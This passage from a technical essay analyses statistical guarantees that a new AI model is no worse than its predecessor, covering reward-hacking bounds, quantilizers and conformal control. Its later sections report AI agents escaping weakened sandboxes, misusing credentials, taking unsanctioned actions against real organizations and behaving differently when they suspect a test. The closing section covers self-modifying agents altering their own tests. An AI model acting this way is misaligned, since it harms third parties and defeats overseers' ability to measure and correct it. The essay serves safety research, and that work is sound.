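Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with 1,000 resampled training examples each time, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 models were within the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Even if the trials were independent, 30 successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 percent, barely under the 10 percent the theorem allows. The trials also provide little evidence about the safety test, because every candidate passed it. An algorithm without the test would have produced the same results, so the pessimistic limit used during training was probably what kept the models within the actual limit.

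A second experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, with 72,000 training examples, 4,000 test prompts and five limits. Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost but has no safety margin or final test.

| Limit on the average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | exceeded | exceeded |
| Chittepu and colleagues | met | met | met | met | met |

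The experiment had only one trial, so it can't give a failure rate for either method. It does show that training against a plain limit can fail to meet that limit when it is strict.

In both experiments τ is an absolute limit, so neither compares the new model's cost with the old one's. It's also unclear what a cost of 0 means, because the cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, and adding 5 to every cost would fit the training data equally well. Safe RLHF gives zero a meaning by adding training terms that raise the cost of harmful responses and lower the cost of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

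The proof also treats "No Solution Found" as safe by definition. In practice, the operator would probably go back to a base model that nobody has tested against the limit. If the base model's average cost is 1 and the limit is 0, the algorithm may reject a candidate with a cost of 0.1 and leave the worse base model running.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Both problems go away if the limit is the reference model's own cost. The operator has both models answer each held-out prompt and takes the difference in cost, d = C(new response) − C(reference response). The new model passes if

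$$\bar d+1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\le\zeta$$

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and ζ is the slack. Adding a constant to every cost changes nothing, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. If the test rejects the new model, the reference model stays in place, and its difference from itself is zero.

With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 2, the margin is 1.645 × 2/√4,000, or about 0.05. This is a small difference in cost. By the formula for preferences, people comparing two responses that far apart would call the higher-cost one more harmful only about 51 percent of the time. A new model exactly as harmful as the reference would still pass only 5 percent of the time with no slack, but 94 percent of the time with a slack of 0.1.

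Some prompts invite harmful answers from any model, so giving both models the same prompts makes the differences between their costs vary less. Suppose each model's costs have a standard deviation of 5, and the two models' costs on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.92. The differences then have a standard deviation of 2. If each model answered its own set of prompts, the standard deviation to use would be 7.1, and the same margin would require 50,000 prompts per model.

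### Harms too rare for the test

Suppose a perfectly reliable judge reads 4,000 answers and finds none harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent at p = 0.00075. The test shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 1 answer in 1,300 is harmful. A service that gives a million answers a day could still produce about 750 harmful ones daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts with no harmful answers.

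The paired test is no better at detecting rare, high-cost answers. If one in 10,000 of the new model's answers has a cost 50 points higher than the reference's, the average difference rises by 0.005, a tenth of the margin.

The prompts that users choose to send can also change. Suppose the new model gives a harmful answer to half of all prompts of a certain kind, and 1 prompt in 10,000 is of that kind. The probability that a sample of 4,000 prompts contains none of them is 67 percent. If more users learn about these prompts and their share rises to 1 in 100, the model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 200.

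### When the score is only a proxy

All these tests measure a learned score, and a model trained to raise that score may find responses that the score overrates. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, relate the score to the true reward through the correlation r between the two on the reference model's responses. They define reward hacking as a policy optimized for the proxy (here, the learned score) earning less true reward than the reference policy. Ruling out reward hacking therefore guarantees that the optimized policy is no worse than the baseline in true reward.

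The derivation of the bound starts by rescaling the true reward and the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference model's responses. Let Z be the rescaled true reward, Z̃ the rescaled proxy, and r their correlation on those responses. The difference W = Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. On the reference model's responses, W has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².

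Now let p_ref and p be the probabilities of each prompt and response under the reference model and the new one. The average of W under the new model is

$$\sum (p-p_{\text{ref}})\,W=\sum\frac{p-p_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{p_{\text{ref}}}}\cdot\sqrt{p_{\text{ref}}}\;W\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where χ² = Σ(p − p_ref)²/p_ref is the chi-squared distance between the models. The left side equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, so

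$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

with both gains in standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.8, the distance 0.25 and the proxy gain 0.4, the subtracted term is √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.3. The true gain is then at least 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. Their bound is

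$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

where g is the proxy gain. In the example this gives 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.14. It is tighter because raising the proxy already accounts for part of the distance between the models, and only the rest can lower the true reward.

Both bounds become positive when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ². The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so the new model has to achieve more than 60 percent of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance when the correlation is 0.8, and more than about 92 percent when it is 0.4. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any correlation below 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

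An operator has to estimate the correlation r. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that r is at least 0.8 if the score's mean squared error on the reference model's responses is at most 20 percent of the true reward's variance. Measuring that error requires trusted ratings of a sample of responses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. In their language-model experiment, they tried several values and chose 0.4 because its policy had the best worst-case return.

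### Chi-squared distance and the usual penalty

Language-model training normally penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, which is the average of ln(p/p_ref) over the new model's responses. The chi-squared distance is the average of p/p_ref − 1 over the same responses, so it increases far more when training makes a previously rare response much more likely.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of response once in 10,000 answers and the new model gives it once in ten. The KL divergence is about 0.6 and the chi-squared distance about 100. If the true reward for these responses is 50 standard deviations below average, they account for only a quarter of the reward's variance under the reference model. A score that doesn't reflect how bad these responses are, but is otherwise accurate, would have a correlation of 0.87 with the true reward under the reference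 model. The new model's average true reward would still be about 5 standard deviations lower.

The next table is for the case where the reference model's scores are normally distributed and the new model is the best one under a KL penalty. The new model's probability for each response is then proportional to the reference model's probability times the exponential of the response's scaled score. The last column is the bound of Liu and colleagues for r = 0.8.

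| Proxy gain | KL divergence | Chi-squared distance | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 8.5 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 54 | −2.6 |

The guaranteed gain peaks early and is gone by a proxy gain of about 1.3, although the KL divergence is still only 0.9.

Long responses make the bound much harder to use. If the two models differ by a chi-squared distance of 0.01 at every token, the distance over 200 tokens is 1.01²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 6.3. At 0.05 per token it is about 17,000, and the bound can't be positive unless the proxy gain is at least 79 standard deviations.

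Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters. A small reward model supplied the proxy and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. The reference model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference between the penalties is small. The results for both penalties also use the strength that gave the best true reward, which an operator couldn't measure.

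### Calibrating how far the new model may go

An operator who knows both models' probabilities can also limit the new model when it answers. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) cap the new model's probability for each response at β times the trusted model's, then rescale the probabilities to add to 1. The result is the trusted model when β is small and the new model when β is large.

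Suppose the models choose between three kinds of answer, and that the detailed risky answers are always harmful:

| | Refusal | Careful answer | Detailed risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| New model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| New model, capped at β = 3.3 | 13.6% | 81.9% | 4.5% |

The new model gives risky answers 30 times as often as the trusted one, so the cap applies to risky answers. To sample from the capped model, the operator draws an answer from the new model, keeps a risky one with probability 3.3/30 = 0.11, and draws again after discarding one.

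The algorithm chooses β using the trusted model's log. It starts with a very small β and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the logged answers to estimate the capped model's harm rate, and adds one imaginary answer that has the largest possible weight and is as harmful as possible. It stops before this estimate exceeds the user's limit α. With 1,000 logged answers and α = 0.05, it would stop near β = 3.3 in the example, where the logged answers give an estimated harm rate of 0.045 and the imaginary answer adds about 0.0045. Conformal methods like this one assume that the next case is a random draw from the same source as the recorded ones, after reweighting if necessary.

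Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm is at most α + max(α, B − α)ε, where B is the largest possible harm of one answer and ε measures the relative change in β when one logged answer is replaced by another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.069. The theorem assumes that the trusted model meets the limit α, so an operator can make the guarantee relative to the baseline by setting α to the trusted model's harm rate plus some slack.

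The guarantee is weaker than a safety test's in that it holds only on average over logs. For example, a limit of 5 percent would allow harm rates of 2 percent after half of all logs and 8 percent after the other half. The paper's algorithm also approximates weights that the proof assumes are exact.

In the paper's language model test, a 14-million-parameter model proposed 32-token sequences in a synthetic problem modeled on the design of biological molecules. The share of invalid sequences rose above 80 percent without the cap but stayed under control with it. Limits above 60 percent led to slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a 60 percent limit is very loose, and a cap on probability ratios is much harder to use for answers hundreds of tokens long.

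### Keeping the old answer case by case

A new model can be better on average and still worse on particular prompts. When Chittepu and colleagues tested their Llama model on 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini rated its answer less harmful than the reference model's on 85 prompts and more harmful on 7. Several recent methods therefore decide case by case whether to use the new option.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does this for robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A second model proposes better instructions, and a learned score predicts whether they will help. The method collects cases in which the new instructions did worse than the original ones, sets a threshold above most of their scores, and uses new instructions only if they score above it. With 99 collected cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new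 instructions would do worse in a future case, the method uses them with probability at most 10 percent. With fewer than nine collected cases, it never uses new instructions. As with δ, the share of accepted changes that are harmful may be higher than 10 percent.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) calibrates when a primary model has to defer to a more cautious guardian model. It limits the average risk, but the guardian's own scores define that risk, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those scores are.

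*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) treats the harder case in which each person receives only one of two options. It recommends the new option for a person only if a statistical test rejects the possibility that they would do well under the old option and badly under the new one. Because only one outcome is observed per person, the test has to infer the missing outcome from other people's results. With language models, the operator can generate both answers to every calibration prompt and have people compare them directly.

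## How far the guarantees reach for open-ended agents

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files and browsing the web. It may work for hours on one task. Comparing two models on the same prompts is simple when each run ends with the answer. But an agent's early actions affect the situations it faces later, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

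### Four ingredients

Between them, the guarantees computed from data rely on four things: a reference policy whose action probabilities the operator knows, repeated independent draws from the conditions of use, a score the operator can measure, and a limit on how far the new policy departs from the reference. (The proofs for rollout and the Simplex architecture use an accurate model of the system instead, and nobody has one for the internet or a company's code.)

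The natural baseline is the agent now in service. Its developer knows the probability of every token it writes, which importance sampling needs, but the weights already vary too much for 200-token responses, and a long run may have 100,000 tokens. Copying the baseline where data are scarce doesn't work either, because two long runs hardly ever pass through the same state. But the operator can still run the old agent, which is all that a paired test against the new agent on the same tasks requires.

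Independent tasks are harder to get than a large number of runs. Suppose an operator wants to show that a new agent's success rate is at most 2 percentage points below the old one's, and the two agents get different results on 36 percent of tasks. If the agents are equally good, a paired test needs about 2,400 tasks. At five hours per task for each agent, that is 24,000 hours of agent time, which a thousand copies can finish in a day. But the tasks might come from only 50 companies. If results on tasks from the same company have a correlation of 0.1, the margin the test can show grows from 2 points to nearly 5.

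Each agent also needs its own copy of every task. The operator can copy the files, but the copy lacks the colleagues who would answer the agent's questions. Assigning live tasks to the agents at random removes the need for copies, but then one agent's changes to a code base affect the other's next task. Giving each company only one of the agents prevents this, but leaves 50 draws instead of 2,400.

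Scores for agents usually measure only whether the agent finished the task. For example, a test that new code works doesn't record whether the agent used a password it found along the way. The operator can add a separate limit for each such behavior, as in Seldonian algorithms, but has to think of the behavior first. Showing that a harm is rare also takes as many clean runs for agents as for single answers, and each agent run takes hours.

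Limiting how far a new agent departs from the old one fails because a small change in probabilities can have large effects. Two agents may agree on nearly every token and differ on the one command that deletes a database. Operators can instead limit the possible effects by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks it can reach. If they save a copy of the environment beforehand, they can undo whatever happens inside, and a person or the old agent can approve any action with effects outside. The sandbox then serves the same purpose as the recoverable region around a fallback controller, provided it has no gaps.

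### Sampling from the best part of a trusted policy

Some guarantees are meant for agents so capable that nobody can list in advance what might go wrong. One comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent meant to win money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

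Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take by their score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probability under the trusted policy.

Let p_ref(a) be the trusted policy's probability of action a. The quantilizer's probability p(a) is p_ref(a)/q for the actions it keeps and zero for the rest, so it never exceeds p_ref(a)/q. For any harm h(a) that is zero or more,

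$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[h]=\sum_a p(a)\,h(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p_{\text{ref}}(a)\,h(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[h]$$

If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in 100,000 tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster at most once in 1,000 tasks. It reaches this limit if all the disastrous actions score in the top 1 percent.

The proof requires only a trusted policy that rarely does harm, not a description of the harm or an estimate of how well the score tracks what people want. No other rule with the same protection scores higher on average. If a rule gave some action more than 1/q times its probability under the trusted policy, a harm caused only by that action would break the bound. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows.

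The next table assumes normally distributed scores and the same trusted policy.

| Fraction q | Average score above the trusted policy's, in standard deviations | Largest possible disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 100 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds less to the score than the last and multiplies the possible harm by ten. The operator can get a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee by subtracting expected harm from each policy's score. The net gain is then at least the gain in score minus (1/q − 1) times the trusted policy's expected harm. If q = 0.01 raises the success rate from 60 to 80 percent, the new policy is provably no worse than the trusted one as long as a disaster does no more harm than about 200 failed tasks.

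The limit on probabilities applies to good actions too. If the trusted policy would solve a hard problem once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in ten million attempts. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that the trusted policy already does fairly well.

The bound also covers only a single choice. An agent that quantilizes at every step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by 1/q each time. With q = 0.01, the factor after three steps is a million, so a baseline probability of 1 in 100,000 gives a bound of 10, and a bound above 1 rules out nothing. Even with q = 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 after 17 steps. To keep the total factor at 100 over 200 steps, q must be about 0.977, so the agent avoids only the worst-scoring 2.3 percent of its options at each step.

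Treating the whole run as one action makes better use of the allowance. The operator has the trusted agent do the task 100 times in separate sandboxes and uses the result with the best score. Any particular run is then at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the agent did the task once, so the same bound holds. If a run's score is the sum of 200 independent, normally distributed step scores, picking the best of 100 runs gains about 35 standard deviations of a single step's score, compared with 11 for quantilizing at every step.

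### Deferring to a mentor

A quantilizer almost never does anything that its trusted policy almost never does. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead let the agent plan freely and, when it can't be confident, defer to a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe.

The agent keeps many models of its environment and weights them by how well they fit its experience. It takes the most probable models until their weights add up to a chosen level β, and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. Roughly, if even the best plan's worst case falls short of what the mentor would achieve, the mentor acts instead.

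Suppose the agent is deciding whether to try a server repair that nobody has tried. A model with weight 0.97 predicts a reward of 0.9. A second model, with weight 0.03, makes the same predictions as the first about everything that has happened, but predicts that this repair will end all future reward. The mentor usually earns 0.6. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and tries the repair. With β = 0.99, it has to consider both, so the repair's worst case is 0 and the agent defers to the mentor. More experience doesn't change this, because the two models differ only in what they predict for an event that has never occurred.

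Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent causes no unprecedented event of a given class, with probability as high as the designer wants. This covers bad events that nobody defined. They also prove that, in the long run, the agent performs at least as well as its mentor, while its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. This no-worse-than-baseline guarantee does not assume that the next state depends only on the present one.

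The guarantee holds only in the long run, so the agent may do worse than the mentor at first. It also assumes that one of the agent's models is true. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the method is tractable only for very simple classes of models. The term "unprecedented" is also hard to apply in practice, because almost everything an agent writes is new in its details. To rule out more kinds of new event, a designer has to raise β, which makes the agent defer more often. Anything the mentor has already done counts as a precedent, including mistakes.

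### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

When the trusted policy is a person, we have records of what the person did but not the probabilities of their actions. The usual substitute is a model that imitates people, such as a language model trained to predict human text. The Kullback–Leibler penalty then measures the distance from this imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2024) argue that this penalty can't be relied on to restrain a strong optimizer.

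If the imitator shows some behavior with probability p, a model that always shows it, and otherwise acts like the imitator, has a divergence of ln(1/p) from the imitator. A limit of 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) therefore lets a model always show a behavior that the imitator shows with probability e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. Over 100,000 tokens, 20 nats is 0.0002 per token. A model that shows the same behavior in 5 percent of runs has a total divergence of 0.8 nats, because the divergence is an average over runs.

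It is harder to explain why an imitator would give a harmful plan even that much probability. If the imitator is a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the person, where hypothesis i has weight wᵢ, it gives any run at least wᵢ times the probability that hypothesis i gives it. An agent that behaves exactly as hypothesis i predicts therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most ln(1/wᵢ), however long the run.

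Most bad hypotheses lose weight as data accumulate because they predict the person's behavior poorly. But a hypothesis that goes wrong only after some event the person has never faced keeps its weight relative to the true one. An optimizer can bring about such an event and then follow a simple plan that earns high reward for the rest of the run. Simple hypotheses start with more weight, and 20 nats is enough for one that takes about 29 bits to describe. The person might never have followed the plan, in which case a penalty measured from the person's true probabilities would have ruled it out.

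Training is unlikely to produce such behavior if only the complete plan earns a reward, since a probability of 2 in a billion means about one example in half a billion runs. But if partial versions also earn some reward, training can raise their probability little by little until the complete plan is common.

Another reply is to shrink the budget. With 5 nats, behavior that the model always shows must have had a probability of at least 0.7 percent under the imitator. But the model also uses some of that budget to learn useful new skills, and even 5 nats easily allows rare harmful runs. Capping the ratio of probabilities, as a quantilizer does, works better. With a cap of 100 on whole runs, behavior with a probability of 2 in a billion can rise only to 2 in ten million. A cap on each token gives much less protection, for the same reason that quantilizing at every step does.

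It's also unclear how closely real language models resemble Bayesian mixtures. The paper judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show exactly this failure, but it reported signs in a fine-tuned language model that the failure could matter in practice. Much stronger agents are in use now, so the judgment about weakness is less reassuring than it was.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. Suppose there are two plausible hypotheses, and one gives three actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while the other gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.6, 0.2 and 0. These add up to 0.8, and the agent may use the remaining 0.2 to ask for help instead of acting. It can't take the third action, since giving that action any probability would make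 its divergence from the imitator infinite. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probabilities are never higher than the person's own, so the penalty is at least as large as one measured from the person. The drawback is that the agent often has to ask for help, and someone has to be there to answer.

### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

Developers' release documents often compare a new model with earlier ones without a theorem that bounds how much worse it can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its results on standard safety evaluations as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. The new model did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It would have failed a guarantee with a separate limit for each objective unless the slack covered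 those losses, and "broadly comparable" doesn't define how much slack is acceptable.

The card also describes the election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's but within the margin of error. This reverses the burden of proof, because a noisier evaluation makes a drop easier to excuse. If the measured drop is 1 point and the margin of error is 2, the true drop could be 3, so a safety test that passed the new model would have to allow a drop of at least 3 points.

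Whether a new model counts as no worse than its predecessor can depend on which predecessor is the baseline. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5. The new model's rate was more than 90 percent lower than Mythos 5's but almost the same as Opus 5.5's. If each rate came from 1,700 separate scenarios, the 0.2-point difference from Opus 5.5 would be a third of its standard error, and the new model would pass a 95 percent test against that baseline only with a slack of at least 0.8 points, a quarter of the older model's rate.

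Mythos 5 is an easy baseline to beat. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet, it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Mythos 5 is still the right baseline for a customer who runs it today and would replace it, but a large improvement over it is irrelevant to a customer who runs Opus 5.5.

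The definition of failure matters as much. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misused what they found in far fewer. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives the rates of use without reasonable authorization as 25.8 percent for Mythos 5, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6 to 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

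The setup around the model made a similarly large difference. Instructions that described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission reduced reaching outside by 68 to 96 percent. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting gaps in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it ran, misaligned use fell to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models. An operator should therefore treat the whole system, including its instructions and checks, as the policy to compare with the baseline. Even with 1,700 independent scenarios, a count of zero can't rule out a true rate of 0.1 percent, so the zeros don't show that the five models are safer than Mythos 5 in that setup.

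### When the model suspects a test

All these comparisons assume that an agent behaves the same in tests as in use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses how often Claude models treat a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Reviewers with access to the models' internal states found this behavior in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how treating a situation as a test changes the model's behavior.

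The effect could make a newer model look safer when it isn't. Suppose two models both misbehave in 1 percent of cases when they suspect a test and in 10 percent otherwise. If the older one suspects a test 36 percent of the time and the newer one 43 percent, their measured rates are 6.8 and 6.1 percent. Yet both would misbehave 10 percent of the time in use if they never suspected a test there. Adding test scenarios would make the measured difference more certain without correcting the error.

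According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. Settling this would require varying how strongly a model suspects it is being tested, while keeping the task the same, and measuring how its behavior changes.

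An agent can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation without internet access, got into real companies' systems because of a misconfiguration. An agent that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real would do harm in such a case, even if it had never misbehaved in ordinary use.

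Logs from real work and training partly get around the problem because they are far larger than any test. After an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. But in most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity for this kind of break-in, so the search doesn't measure a failure rate. Its result also depends on how much the automatic reviewers miss.

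### A baseline that moves at every release

Small allowed losses add up in comparisons with the latest model, as they do in repeated tests against the latest policy. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents, makes a similar complaint about capability thresholds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing expert teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that this didn't cross Anthropic's threshold, but asks what number would have. Four more increases of the same proportion would bring the figure to about 150 days without any single release looking like a jump.

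Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the newer models it covers. The report acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

What is known about the baseline can also change. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. A proof that a new model was no worse than an earlier one would still have been valid, but less reassuring.

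### Agents that change themselves

Some agents rewrite their own code. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) gives the strictest rule for accepting such changes. A Gödel machine makes a change only after it has proved that the change is better by its current goals. It may replace those goals, or delete the part of itself that searches for proofs, under the same condition. Such proofs are hard to get when noisy results are the only measure of a system's performance.

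The statistical Gödel machines of Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a test, and confirm each change in a separate step after proposing it. The separation matters because, as *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues, a gain on validation data isn't enough to justify a change unless the set of versions the agent could reach stays limited relative to the amount of data.

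Hoeffding's inequality shows how quickly this matters. Suppose an agent tests versions of itself on the same 10,000 tasks, each scored as success or failure. If it can choose among only 1,000 versions, then with 95 percent confidence, no version's measured success rate is more than 2.2 points above its true rate. If each change adds a new on-or-off option, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions after 100 changes, and the margin is 6 points. After 1,000 changes it is nearly 19 points, so a measured gain of 5 points is not enough for this bound to establish that the agent improved.

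If each confirmation uses a fresh set of tasks, the margin no longer depends on the number of possible versions. With Wu and colleagues' way of dividing the error budget, the 100th test has a margin of 2.5 points on 10,000 new tasks. By then the agent has used a million tasks, all of which must resemble its future work.

The test also covers only the objective it measures, and an agent may be able to change the test itself. A Gödel machine would have to prove that such a change was an improvement, but a statistical test has no such protection. A change that lets the agent see the test tasks in advance raises its score, so it passes, and every later result is worthless. The operator therefore has to keep the test's code, tasks and pass mark on machines that the agent can't reach. In the weakened sandboxes, even the best-behaved recent models tried to reach outside in at least a fifth of cases.
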